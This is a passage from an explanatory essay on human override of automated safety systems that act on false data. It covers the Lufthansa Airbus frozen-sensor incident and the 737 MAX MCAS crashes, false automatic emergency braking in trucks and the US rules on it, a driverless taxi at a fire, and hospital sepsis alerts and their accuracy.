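As the aircraft passed about 19,500 feet, where the air was −35°C, the vanes of angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 froze. They kept showing about 4.5°, which was plausible at that point. But the angle at which stall protection engages falls as an aircraft flies faster, because a wing stalls at a lower angle at high speed. By the time the aircraft approached 31,000 feet, the threshold had dropped to 4.2°, below the frozen reading.

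The co-pilot noticed something odd on the speed display, disconnected the autopilot and briefly pushed the nose down. Stall protection engaged immediately and pushed the nose down further. He pulled the stick back by as much as three-quarters of its travel, but the aircraft kept descending, at up to 4,000 feet a minute. After about 45 seconds he said that the aircraft was barely responding, and the commander took over and pulled the stick fully back. The aircraft levelled off at 27,000 feet.

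The computers compared the three sensors and rejected the only working one because it differed from the other two.

The commander could now hold the aircraft level, but only by keeping the stick more than halfway back. An Airbus stick works differently while stall protection is active, when its position sets a target angle of attack for the computers. Releasing the stick sets the angle at which protection begins, and pulling it fully back sets the maximum. Since the computers were reading a constant 4.5°, the commander in effect had to hold the stick where it set a target of 4.5°. The maximum also falls as speed increases, so at a high enough speed even pulling the stick fully back would set a target below the frozen reading. Airbus later warned crews that in this situation they might be unable to stop the dive with the stick at all.

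The crew checked the airspeed against the handbook's tables of pitch and engine power and found it correct, which was good evidence that the aircraft was not about to stall. The handbook had no procedure for their problem. They reset two computers, one after the other, but neither reset helped. At 8:24, about 20 minutes after the dive began, they sent a text message to Lufthansa's technicians on the ground.

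A failure message on board pointed to sensor 3, the healthy one, and the technicians suggested switching off its air-data unit if necessary. The crew did so at 8:36, but nothing changed because the computers had already rejected that unit. At 8:52 the technicians wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen and that the crew could switch off both of their units. Five minutes later they added that switching off unit 2 might be enough.

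At 8:59 the crew switched off unit 2. With unit 3 already rejected, the flight control system had only one source of angle-of-attack data, so it changed to alternate law and stall protection stopped. The commander no longer had to hold the stick back, and the autopilot worked again. The crew spent much of the remaining flight learning how the aircraft behaved in this state, and landed safely at 9:49.

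The false protection lasted 55 minutes before a single switch ended it, and the Lufthansa pilots spent nearly all of that time finding out which switch to use. On 8 December, Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three air-data units if stall protection engaged wrongly in this way. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made the procedure compulsory the next day. Later crews with the same fault could follow a written instruction instead of having to exchange messages with the ground, as the Lufthansa pilots did.

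Two vanes had frozen together before, on an Airbus flight near Perpignan, France, in 2008. According to Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit that promotes aviation safety, water had entered the two sensors during a rinse three days earlier and turned to ice. The crew deliberately slowed down to demonstrate stall protection, which did not engage because the frozen vanes showed a safe angle. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing all seven people on board. The same fault can therefore activate stall protection needlessly in a fast climb or prevent it from activating in slow flight. Comparing three sensors does not detect the fault if two of them are wrong in the same way.

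### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 is an older design than either Airbus, and its pilots' controls are still linked mechanically to the elevators. For the MAX version, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), describes it as part of a system that improves the aircraft's pitch handling at certain speeds and angles of attack. When the angle of attack was high, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. If the stabiliser tilts far enough, the elevators hinged to the back of it cannot counteract it.

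Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. According to a summary of *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), from Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT), MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which was faulty. The aircraft had a second sensor, but MCAS did not compare their readings. The summary also describes MCAS as "undisclosed" because Boeing had not told pilots about it.

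The pilots could counteract MCAS with thumb switches that moved the stabiliser electrically. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, by a trade analyst, explains that using the switches also reset MCAS so that it could act again, when it should have waited until the angle of attack had fallen below its threshold. With the sensor stuck at a high value, MCAS lowered the nose, the pilot raised it, and MCAS lowered it again. The Lion Air pilots lost control after 24 rounds. Even a pilot with a 95% chance of fully countering each activation would have only about a 29% chance of countering 24 in a row, if the attempts were independent.

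MCAS also removed an override that pilots might have expected. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the stabiliser from automatically pushing the nose down, but Boeing designed MCAS to keep working when the pilot pulled back.

### Why the cutoff switches were not enough

The pilots had one more override, a pair of switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. Fortune (2018) described flipping them as a decades-old emergency procedure and reported that an expert thought it reasonable to ask why the crew had not done so in roughly ten minutes.

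The difficulty was partly that the pilots had to recognise the fault first. The procedure was for a runaway stabiliser, which pilots learn to recognise as continuous movement, but MCAS stopped whenever they used the thumb switches and started again seconds later. The faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and it produced conflicting airspeed readings, for which pilots have other checklists. The Jakarta Post (2019) reported that KNKT listed both the design errors and the lack of information on how to deal with failures among the causes.

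After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of the cutoff procedure, but this did not prevent a second crash. On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, received false data from one sensor after take-off. Ethiopia's investigators reported the following month that the crew had used the cutoff switches. These switches disable the pilots' electric control of the stabiliser as well as MCAS, leaving only a hand-turned wheel. The stabiliser was already tilted nose-down, and at high speed the force of the air on the tail can make the wheel too stiff to turn. The first officer tried it and said it was not working. Shortly afterwards the flight recorder registered electric stabiliser movements again, which means the power was back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

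So the override worked only if the crew used it early, or raised the nose with the thumb switches before cutting the power. If a crew fought MCAS for a while before correctly identifying the problem, cutting the power might no longer restore control.

### The flight before the Lion Air crash

The Lion Air aircraft had shown the same fault a day earlier, on a flight from Bali to Jakarta, and had landed safely. The head of KNKT confirmed that an off-duty pilot qualified on the aircraft had been in the cockpit, according to Khaosod English's *Official* (2019). The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that this third pilot had told the crew to cut power to the motor driving the nose down.

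His presence is well established because KNKT also interviewed him, according to *KNKT confirms presence of third pilot who saved earlier Lion Air flight* (Swaragita, 2019). His exact contribution is less certain because the Los Angeles Times relied on unnamed people familiar with the investigation. A third pilot might have helped because he had no controls to hold or checklist to read, so he could watch the stabiliser wheel turning while the others dealt with the warnings.

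On this flight, a crew who had never heard of MCAS stopped it with the switches, but that doesn't show that two pilots could be relied on to do so. The flight also shows how an override can hide a fault. The crew continued to Jakarta with the stall warning shaking the captain's column for almost all of the roughly 90-minute flight, then made an incomplete entry in the aircraft's defect log. Mechanics did not correct the fault, and the next crew took off without learning what had saved the previous one.

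### What regulators changed

Authorities around the world grounded the 737 MAX after the Ethiopian crash. The FAA allowed it to return in November 2020, after Boeing had changed both the conditions under which MCAS acts and the pilots' power to resist it. Boeing lists the main changes to the software:

- MCAS acts only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree.
- It acts only once in response to a false reading, instead of repeatedly.
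- Its effect always stays within a limit that the pilot can overcome by pulling the control column.

If the sensors disagree, MCAS switches off. It may then fail to activate when it would have been useful, but Leeham News points out that pilots do not need MCAS to fly the aircraft. Since a missed activation therefore does little harm and a false one can crash the aircraft, it makes sense to require more evidence before MCAS acts.

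Aviation Today (2020) reported that the FAA also required rerouted stabiliser wiring, a sensor test and a check flight for each aircraft, and a warning when the sensors disagree, which Boeing had previously sold as an option. US airlines had to train pilots for MCAS failures in a simulator, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns*. EASA described its own set of software changes, rewiring, training and revised manuals as "complete only in its entirety".

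Requiring both sensors to agree would have blocked the false activations on the Lion Air and Ethiopian flights. It would not necessarily block a false activation caused by two vanes frozen at the same angle, as on the Lufthansa flight. In that case the pilots would depend on the other two changes, which limit what a false activation can do.

### What the crews knew and how long they had

| Flight | What the crew knew | What control they had | How long it took |
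|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 | Some instruments were wrong, but not that the false data could move the elevators | No response to the stick, then normal control | About 2 seconds in the first dive and nearly 3 in the second |
| Lufthansa 1829 | The airspeed was right; technicians later suggested that two sensors had frozen | Level flight with the stick held well back | About a minute to stop the descent, 55 minutes to end the false protection |
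| Lion Air, flight before the crash | Nothing about MCAS; a third pilot reportedly identified the motor | Thumb switches and cutoff switches | Landed after about 90 minutes |
| Lion Air 610 | Nothing about MCAS | The same switches | Crashed after 13 minutes |
| Ethiopian 302 | The cutoff procedure | The same switches, but a hand wheel that did not work | Crashed after 6 minutes |

Both Airbus aircraft, which had hard limits, landed. The two aircraft that crashed were 737s, whose pilots could in theory counteract the software at any time. These five flights don't show that hard limits are safer in general, because they are too few to separate the effects of design and altitude. The Airbus crews were above 30,000 feet when their aircraft dived, while the 737 crews had just taken off.

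The cases suggest that how much a machine can do on a false reading matters more than whether its limits are hard or soft. On Qantas 72, the pilot had no control, but the software could move the elevators by only 10°, for about two seconds, and much less near the ground. Pilots could correct each MCAS activation, but the activations added up, and the software did not stop them from tilting the stabiliser beyond what the elevators could overcome.

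Even when the pilots could tell that an alarm was false, they had no quick way to cancel it. The Qantas captain distrusted his instruments before the first dive, and the Lufthansa crew confirmed that their airspeed was correct, but both crews still needed to know which unit to switch off. On the Qantas flight, a message and a light pointed to unit 1, but the displayed instructions did not include shutting it down. On the Lufthansa flight, a failure message pointed to the healthy sensor.

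The Qantas pilots called their maintenance staff, the Lufthansa pilots got a remedy from technicians, and the Bali crew reportedly got theirs from a passenger in the cockpit. Help from someone not flying the aircraft can evidently be valuable, but the Lufthansa technicians took about half an hour to find the remedy, and both 737s that crashed were in the air for less than half that time.

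## What happens when vehicles brake or stop for no reason?

When automatic emergency braking comes on by mistake, a truck driver has a few seconds to respond, compared with the 55 minutes the Lufthansa pilots had to find the right switch. The people in most danger may be in the vehicle behind. But the system also prevents many crashes, because it acts when a driver is distracted, asleep or slow to react. US regulators have spent years deciding how well it must work and whether drivers may switch it off.

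### How the software decides to brake

A radar at the front of the vehicle, often paired with a camera, measures the distance to objects ahead and how fast the gap is closing. The software predicts the vehicle's path and ignores objects outside it. For each remaining object, it divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision. A truck travelling at 90 km/h (25 metres per second) towards a stopped car 100 metres away would reach it in four seconds.

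According to *Active Brake Assist (ABA)*, part of Freightliner's 2021 driver's manual for the Cascadia long-distance truck, the system sounds a warning and shows it on the display. If the risk of a collision persists, the system brakes partially, and if the driver still does not react, it brakes fully.

Waiting would give the software better evidence, but it would leave the truck less distance to stop. A truck that can slow by 6 metres per second every second needs about 52 metres to stop from 90 km/h, so full braking has to start about two seconds before the truck would otherwise reach the object. At that distance, the software may not yet be able to detect that an object is above or beside the road.

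Overpasses cause false alerts because radar detects metal well but identifies it poorly. In Overdrive's *Avoiding 'false alerts'*, Fred Andersky of Bendix, which makes truck braking systems, explained that the signal reaches 500 to 600 feet ahead. As a truck climbs a hill, the beam can hit a metal sign on a bridge beyond the top. Because the sign is stationary, the truck closes on it at the same speed as it would on a stopped car, so the software has to distinguish the two by height or shape.

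On a curve, the object straight ahead may be a guardrail that the driver is about to steer past. The software can estimate the bend from the steering and the truck's rotation, but not well until the driver starts to turn. In a complaint reproduced in VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11485792*, a driver reports that a 2020 Cascadia braked hard for about half a second on a slight left curve because of a vehicle stopped in a paved turnout. The driver could see that the vehicle was out of the lane and, after earlier false warnings, had expected the system to react.

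A radar can also work properly while the software uses the wrong mounting position for it. In November 2026, Paccar recalled more than 6,000 Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks from model year 2027 for this reason (recall number 26V744). According to Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*, the software failed to save the radar's settings and reverted to a default position too far to the left. It could then treat a stationary or slow object in the left lane as being in the truck's path. By 4 November, Paccar had received eight reports and eight warranty claims, none involving an injury. It estimated that 0.1% of the recalled trucks, or about six, had the defect. A driver can't correct this error from the cab, but a dealer can update the software.

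Poor calibration can also cause false negatives. Altec, which makes utility trucks, recalled 55 vehicles because nobody had recalibrated the braking system after the front radar was moved. This could delay braking, according to FleetOwner's *Recall Roundup*.

Manufacturers can also make their systems react less to objects they cannot clearly identify. Andersky said that Bendix's system warned about stationary objects but did not brake for them, while some competitors' systems braked for them unnecessarily. Bendix removed the stationary-object alert in a later version, so the system no longer warns about anything it cannot identify as a vehicle ahead. Drivers should get fewer warnings about signs and bridges, but they would also get no warning about a large piece of cargo lying in the lane.

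### What the driver can do

A Cascadia driver can cancel emergency braking by pressing the accelerator past a point of resistance called kickdown. This makes the braking a soft stop, since she needs nobody's permission to override it. But she has to be sure that the road is clear and then accelerate, when a collision warning normally calls for braking. If this takes her two seconds, full braking would already have slowed the truck from 90 km/h to about 47.

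The exact pedal movement matters too. In April 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards and investigates defects, sent *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026) to Daimler Trucks North America, which makes Freightliner and Western Star trucks. NHTSA asked which driver actions override the braking, how far and for how long she must press the pedal, and whether she must first release the accelerator completely. A driver cruising on a highway may already have her foot on the accelerator, so having to lift it first would take time. NHTSA had begun investigating the trucks almost three years before it sent these questions.

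Andersky said that a driver could override Bendix's automatic braking system by accelerating into another lane to pass, but that doesn't help if the lane is occupied. Newer Bendix systems may also hold the brakes on after braking automatically.

Drivers can switch the system off altogether on some trucks but not others. Freightliner describes the 2021 Cascadia's system as "always on". Some Western Star 49X trucks have an off switch in a settings menu. Daimler Trucks North America's *SS 722-WST 2022 49X ABA off Switch Instructions* (2021) covers trucks built before 10 November 2020 on which incorrect software settings prevented drivers from turning the braking off, although the owners had paid for the switch. A technician had to connect diagnostic software and change the settings.

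### The investigation of Daimler's trucks

NHTSA opened its investigation on 26 May 2023, after 18 complaints about Freightliner Cascadias. The investigation covered an estimated 250,000 Daimler trucks from model years 2017 to 2022. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2023) describes complaints that some trucks braked briefly and lost little speed, while others stopped completely in the travel lane. Several drivers said the problem arose near bridges and overhead signs, according to Trucking Dive.

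NHTSA's laboratory had tested a Cascadia by driving it towards a steel plate of the kind road crews lay over trenches, and the truck braked hard. Daimler replied that the plate was not representative of real driving.

On 23 October 2025, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) gives much higher totals:

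| | May 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 18 | 347 |
| Reports involving a crash | 0 | 24 |
| Reports alleging an injury | 0 | 13 |
| Reports with a fatality | 0 | 1 |

Most of the added reports came from Daimler's own records, which NHTSA did not have when it opened the case, so the increase doesn't show that the trucks got worse. The single death is also uncertain, because the same document lists one fatal incident but zero people killed. NHTSA has not concluded that false braking caused the death or any of the crashes.

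The 347 reports amount to about one for every 720 trucks. This ratio is a poor measure of how often the brakes come on by mistake, since a driver who briefly loses a little speed may never report it. Daimler told NHTSA that the vast majority of false activations were very short and slowed the truck by five miles per hour. That may be typical, but the investigation is mainly about activations that lasted longer or slowed the truck more.

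NHTSA compared different systems on the same truck models. The versions of Daimler's Detroit Assurance system all failed at similar rates, while trucks with a competing system, Wabco OnGuard, had a significantly lower rate of claims. Daimler could therefore probably have reduced false activations by using technology that was already available. The comparison does not show which system was safer overall, because NHTSA did not report how often each one missed a real collision.

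Detroit Diesel's *Advancing the Standard of Active Brake Assist* (2025) claims that the newest Cascadia's system detects objects better, with improved cameras and radar. It appeared the day before NHTSA upgraded its investigation, which doesn't cover the new trucks. In VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11524587*, the driver of a 2023 Cascadia, also outside the investigation, reported that the truck briefly braked as hard as it could at an overpass on an open highway.

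### Drivers' accounts

In Overdrive's *AEBs ready for prime time?*, Daniel Bolander, who owns three Western Star 49X trucks, described several false alarms. One truck slowed on an empty highway "like it saw a ghost or something". Another braked for barriers where roadworks had shifted the lanes, and another braked for an oncoming vehicle on a bend.

The worst case happened near Cincinnati, when Bolander's son-in-law was hauling steel on a flatbed trailer. Vehicles were merging ahead because a lane was ending, and the truck braked hard. The load slid forward, and lengths of angle iron punched small holes in the sleeping compartment behind the driver's seat. Bolander said his son-in-law was lucky not to have been killed. Without the truck's data, nobody can say whether one of the merging vehicles was too close. The driver could also have shifted the load by braking hard himself, but he might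 have braked more gently because he knew what was behind him.

False activations are more dangerous on snow and ice. Harley Moore, who had driven trucks for 27 years, told regulators that one nearly made him crash on a slick Pennsylvania highway. In Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*, another driver, Carrie Moore, said that false braking made her truck jackknife on a snowy Michigan road and nearly hit the median. Freightliner warns in its manual that the system does not account for road and weather conditions. A driver on ice may know that braking hard is more dangerous than the possible obstacle, so she can have good reason to override even a true alarm.

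Most of the people who gave these accounts oppose a mandate, and Land Line is the magazine of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which has campaigned against one. The drivers can reliably report a sudden stop on an empty road, but they are less reliable about its cause. Several blamed the shadow of a bridge. A shadow can confuse a camera but does not reflect radar, so on some trucks the bridge itself may have caused the stop.

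Some critics of automatic braking still see value in it. Albert Beavers, who had driven trucks with the technology for five years, told regulators that it worked well in clear, dry conditions and normal traffic. The Truck & Engine Manufacturers Association called it a proven safety technology but warned that it could do harm if it reacted too aggressively or unnecessarily.

### How many crashes does it prevent?

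The best evidence for automatic braking on trucks comes from comparing crash rates. In a 2021 study by Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, heavy trucks with automatic braking had 41% fewer rear-end crashes per mile driven than those without it, and 12% fewer crashes of all kinds. The evidence for cars is more extensive. A partnership of carmakers and the US government reported in 2025 that automatic braking had cut cars' rear-end crashes by about half, and by somewhat more in newer models.

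Teoh also found that trucks with only a collision warning had 44% fewer rear-end crashes. This suggests that much of the benefit could come from alerting the driver, who then decides what to do. It doesn't prove that a warning is as good as automatic braking, because companies that buy different equipment may also differ in drivers and routes. But if most truck drivers respond to warnings, the advantage that Inagaki and Sheridan calculated for automatic braking is smaller.

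An earlier US field study, published in 2016, followed 150 trucks for about 3 million miles. It recorded false activations but no rear-end crashes of the type the systems were designed to prevent. Those crashes are so rare that their absence over 3 million miles doesn't prove much, and manufacturers have since changed their sensors and software. Teoh's crash rates are better evidence of the benefit.

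Since 2015, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but cannot make rules, has called for collision-avoidance systems on new trucks. In 2023, NHTSA and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, proposed to require automatic braking on new heavy vehicles. NHTSA and FMCSA's *Heavy Vehicle Automatic Emergency Braking; AEB Test Devices* (2023) estimates that the rule would eventually prevent 19,118 crashes, 8,814 injuries and 155 deaths a year. Part of this benefit would come from electronic stability control, which the rule would also extend to more vehicles.

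The reported harm from false braking is far smaller. Suppose only one in ten crashes caused by false braking was reported to NHTSA or Daimler, and the national fleet of heavy vehicles is 50 times as large as the group of trucks under investigation. The 24 reported crashes would then represent 12,000 over several years, which is still fewer than the two agencies expect the rule to prevent in one year.

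That is a strong argument for fitting automatic braking, but a weaker one for preventing drivers from cancelling it. Most of these benefits come from braking for drivers who would not have braked in time, and a driver who has not noticed the car ahead will not try to cancel the braking. Letting drivers override the braking with the accelerator loses the benefit only when a driver wrongly dismisses the alarm or presses the wrong pedal in panic. An off switch loses more because it also prevents correct activations.

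### The US standard for cars

NHTSA issued FMVSS 127, a standard for automatic emergency braking in light vehicles, in May 2024. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* applies to vehicles of up to 4,536 kg (10,000 pounds). In tests, a car must avoid hitting a stopped vehicle from up to 80 km/h without the driver's help, and from up to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes. It must also avoid pedestrians, including in the dark.

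Manufacturers may not provide a control that puts the braking system in a mode that no longer meets the standard. There are a few exceptions:

- Police vehicles may have a secure control for switching it off.
- The system may turn off when the driver selects tow mode or a low-range four-wheel-drive setting.
- It may also turn off when another vehicle system would interfere with it.

Automatic emergency braking must normally turn back on each time the driver starts the car, except when the car was left in a low-range off-road setting. FMVSS 127 therefore largely eliminates the off switch. It does not require that drivers be able to cancel a single activation, and it includes no test of how quickly they could.

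It does limit false braking, using two tests at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel trench plate, the same kind of object that made the Cascadia brake. In the other, it drives between two stationary dummy cars placed 4.5 metres apart. In both, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g to the deceleration from the driver's own braking. At 0.25 g, a car loses almost 9 km/h every second, so a car can pass even if it brakes noticeably for no reason.

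Neither test covers the situations that truck drivers complain about most. The standard requires testers to use a straight, dry road with no bridge, overhead sign or gantry above it, and to avoid rain, fog and low sun. These conditions make results repeatable, but a car that brakes at every overpass could still pass both tests.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, sued to block the standard in January 2025, partly over false alarms. John Bozzella, who leads the group, argued that without major changes the standard would make cars drive erratically and confuse their drivers. His argument is plausible, since software that must detect a stopped car from farther away has to act on weaker evidence. But carmakers also save money if the standard is weaker. The court put the case on hold in February 2025, according to the National Law Review.

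On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. The extension is only a proposal, though some reports described it as final. In NHTSA's early tests of 2025 models, automatic braking systems struggled at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary.

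If the standard works as NHTSA expects, delaying it will mean more deaths and injuries. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, notes that the agency had estimated the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million. Some of that benefit remains during the delay, because 20 carmakers had already fitted some form of automatic braking to at least 95% of their vehicles by the end of 2023. The delay therefore affects how well the brakes must work rather than whether cars have them.

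### The stalled rule for trucks

Trucks have no equivalent standard. In 2021, Congress ordered regulators to require automatic braking on many new heavy vehicles within two years, and to require that it be in use whenever the vehicle is operating. A joint proposal that NHTSA and FMCSA published in July 2023 would prohibit drivers of covered trucks from switching the system off for a journey, even if the manufacturer had provided a switch.

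Opponents objected that the technology was not ready. OOIDA wrote that its members feared an 80,000-pound truck could brake to a complete stop for no reason. Lewie Pugh, its executive vice president, told a House committee in 2024 that results from cars might not carry over to trucks. A tanker full of moving liquid, for example, has to stop differently from a van trailer loaded with paper towels, as Land Line's *NHTSA* reports. The group that represents roadside truck inspectors also objected, on behalf of brake manufacturers, that the proposed tests required trucks to avoid crashes entirely, while manufacturers had designed these systems to help drivers and make crashes less severe.

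Regulators expected to issue a final rule in early 2025, but the new administration decided to review it again. The regulators then planned a revised proposal for 2026, which had not appeared by late November. The investigation of Daimler's trucks was also still open.

### Driverless cars at fires

Land Line cites research by Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, which found that driverless cars also stop abruptly for no reason. People on board may have no way to intervene. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed to let manufacturers leave out the brake pedal in vehicles that have no other driving controls. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that one argument for this is that a passenger could press the pedal by accident or deliberately interfere with the software.

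The person who needs to stop or move a driverless car may be standing outside it. In January 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise approached hoses at a fire in San Francisco. The city's transport agencies told a state regulator that firefighters tried to keep the car off the hoses but could not stop it until they broke one of its front windows. The firefighters had to act as the car's operators, but it had no control designed for them to use.

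Since 2018, California has required companies that test cars without a driver to give emergency services a written plan. The plan must explain how to contact the remote operator, move the car off the road and confirm that its autonomous mode is off. Assembly Bill 1777, a state law passed in 2024, requires companies from 1 July 2026 to staff an emergency telephone line and equip each car with a voice link, so that responders beside it can speak to a remote operator. The law also lets emergency officials tell a company to keep its cars out of an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area.

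Two minutes is fast enough to keep cars away from a street where a fire crew has just arrived, but too slow for a car already there. At 15 km/h, a car 40 metres from a hose reaches it in less than ten seconds. In that time, a firefighter using the voice link would have to get an answer, explain the problem and persuade someone who may not be able to see the hose.

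## What happens in hospitals when an alert has the force of an order?

Most hospital alerts only put a warning on a screen, whereas an automatic brake slows a truck by itself. A nurse or doctor has to carry out any response, such as examining the patient, taking blood or starting a drip, and can in principle decide not to. Whether they can in practice depends on what the hospital's rules require after an alert and who must approve exceptions.

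Sepsis alerts come with especially urgent instructions. Doctors usually treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with antibiotics and intravenous fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research showing that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in mortality. Hospitals therefore have good reason to want nurses to act on an alert before anyone has confirmed it.

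### A dialysis patient in Nevada

Adam Hart has been a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, for 14 years. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, he describes a day when he was helping in the emergency department. An ambulance had just brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. While Hart listened to the crew's report, the hospital's software flagged her for sepsis.

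The charge nurse, who runs the shift, told Hart to put the woman in a room immediately, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the hospital's protocol required. When Hart examined her, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Dialysis cleans the blood of people whose kidneys are failing, and they may be unable to get rid of extra fluid. Hart warned that the fluids could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give them anyway because of the alert, and he refused.

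A doctor who overheard the argument stepped in and ordered dopamine, a drug that raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid. Hart believes this prevented a life-threatening complication. The doctor's choice supports him, but nobody can know what the fluids would have done.

The software only flagged the patient, and the flag may have been correct. Hart objected to the treatment rather than the diagnosis, and Scientific American does not report whether the woman had sepsis. The protocol called for fluids, and the charge nurse turned that into an order for this patient. If the patient did have sepsis, a better prediction model would not have helped, but an exception in the protocol for dialysis patients might have. The hospital could have added that exception without changing the software.

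Hart was technically able to override the instruction, but he had to defy a colleague in charge of the shift to do it, and the dispute ended only because a doctor happened to be within earshot. The hospital told Scientific American that it could not comment on a specific case, but described AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its staff.

### A leukaemia patient in California

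Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, followed an alert that she thought was wrong, according to *Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review article that relays a Wall Street Journal report. The software flagged one of her patients for sepsis, and Beebe was sure that it had not accounted for his leukaemia. Her explanation is plausible, because leukaemia changes the number of white blood cells, which doctors also use as a sign of infection.

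Beebe said that hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol once the software flagged a patient. She would have needed a doctor's approval to override it, and she could have faced discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this put him at risk of infection and could add to his bill. The test was negative for sepsis.

UC Davis disputed her description of the rules. It said that protocols such as taking blood after a sepsis alert are recommended but not required, and that nurses do not face discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care". It added that a nurse who feels strongly that the protocol makes no sense for a patient should use her clinical judgement and contact the physician.

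In both versions, the nurse calls a doctor. The versions differ on whether she needs the doctor's permission to override the alert or only has to tell him, and on what happens to her if she is wrong. If UC Davis is right about its written policy, Beebe either did not know the policy or did not trust it, and the alert still had the force of an order for her.

Beebe's case is weaker evidence of harm than Hart's. Her patient had a blood test he didn't need, whereas Hart's patient could have ended up with fluid in her lungs. Leukaemia also makes infections more dangerous, so a hospital could reasonably prefer testing such patients too often to missing one with sepsis. Beebe's stronger complaint is that she could not find out why the software had flagged her patient. If she had known that a blood count had triggered the alert, she could have told the doctor exactly what the software had misread.

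### How often are sepsis alerts right?

It is unclear whose software either hospital used. The most closely studied model comes from Epic Systems, which makes the patient-record software in many US hospitals. Epic released the model's first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Researchers usually grade such models by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Epic's own studies put its first version between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUROC of only 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan (reported in Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research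 finds*).

Part of the gap came from how sepsis was defined. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so she learns little from a high score after that. Other hospitals' results ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found 0.65.

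Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four US health systems that had each tuned it. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's alarm threshold so that the model detected 60% of sepsis cases.

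| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who developed sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. At the same detection rate, the old version's positive predictive value was only 7% to 14%. But at least three in four of the patients the new version flagged did not develop sepsis. MetroHealth had the best AUROC and the fewest false alarms per healthy patient, but a patient flagged there was less likely to develop sepsis than one flagged in Oregon, because the base rate of sepsis was less than a third as high.

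These percentages count each patient once. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. Wong and colleagues estimated that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the total considerably but did not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

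The model also failed to flag 40% of sepsis cases at the chosen threshold, and it cannot give a reliable score during a patient's first hour without a blood count. The study excluded the 30% of Michigan sepsis cases affected by this limitation. A nurse who waited for the software before worrying about a patient would therefore often be too late. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses in Michigan, told the Wall Street Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations.

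Hospitals have been slow to switch to the better version. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, by Epic's count, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

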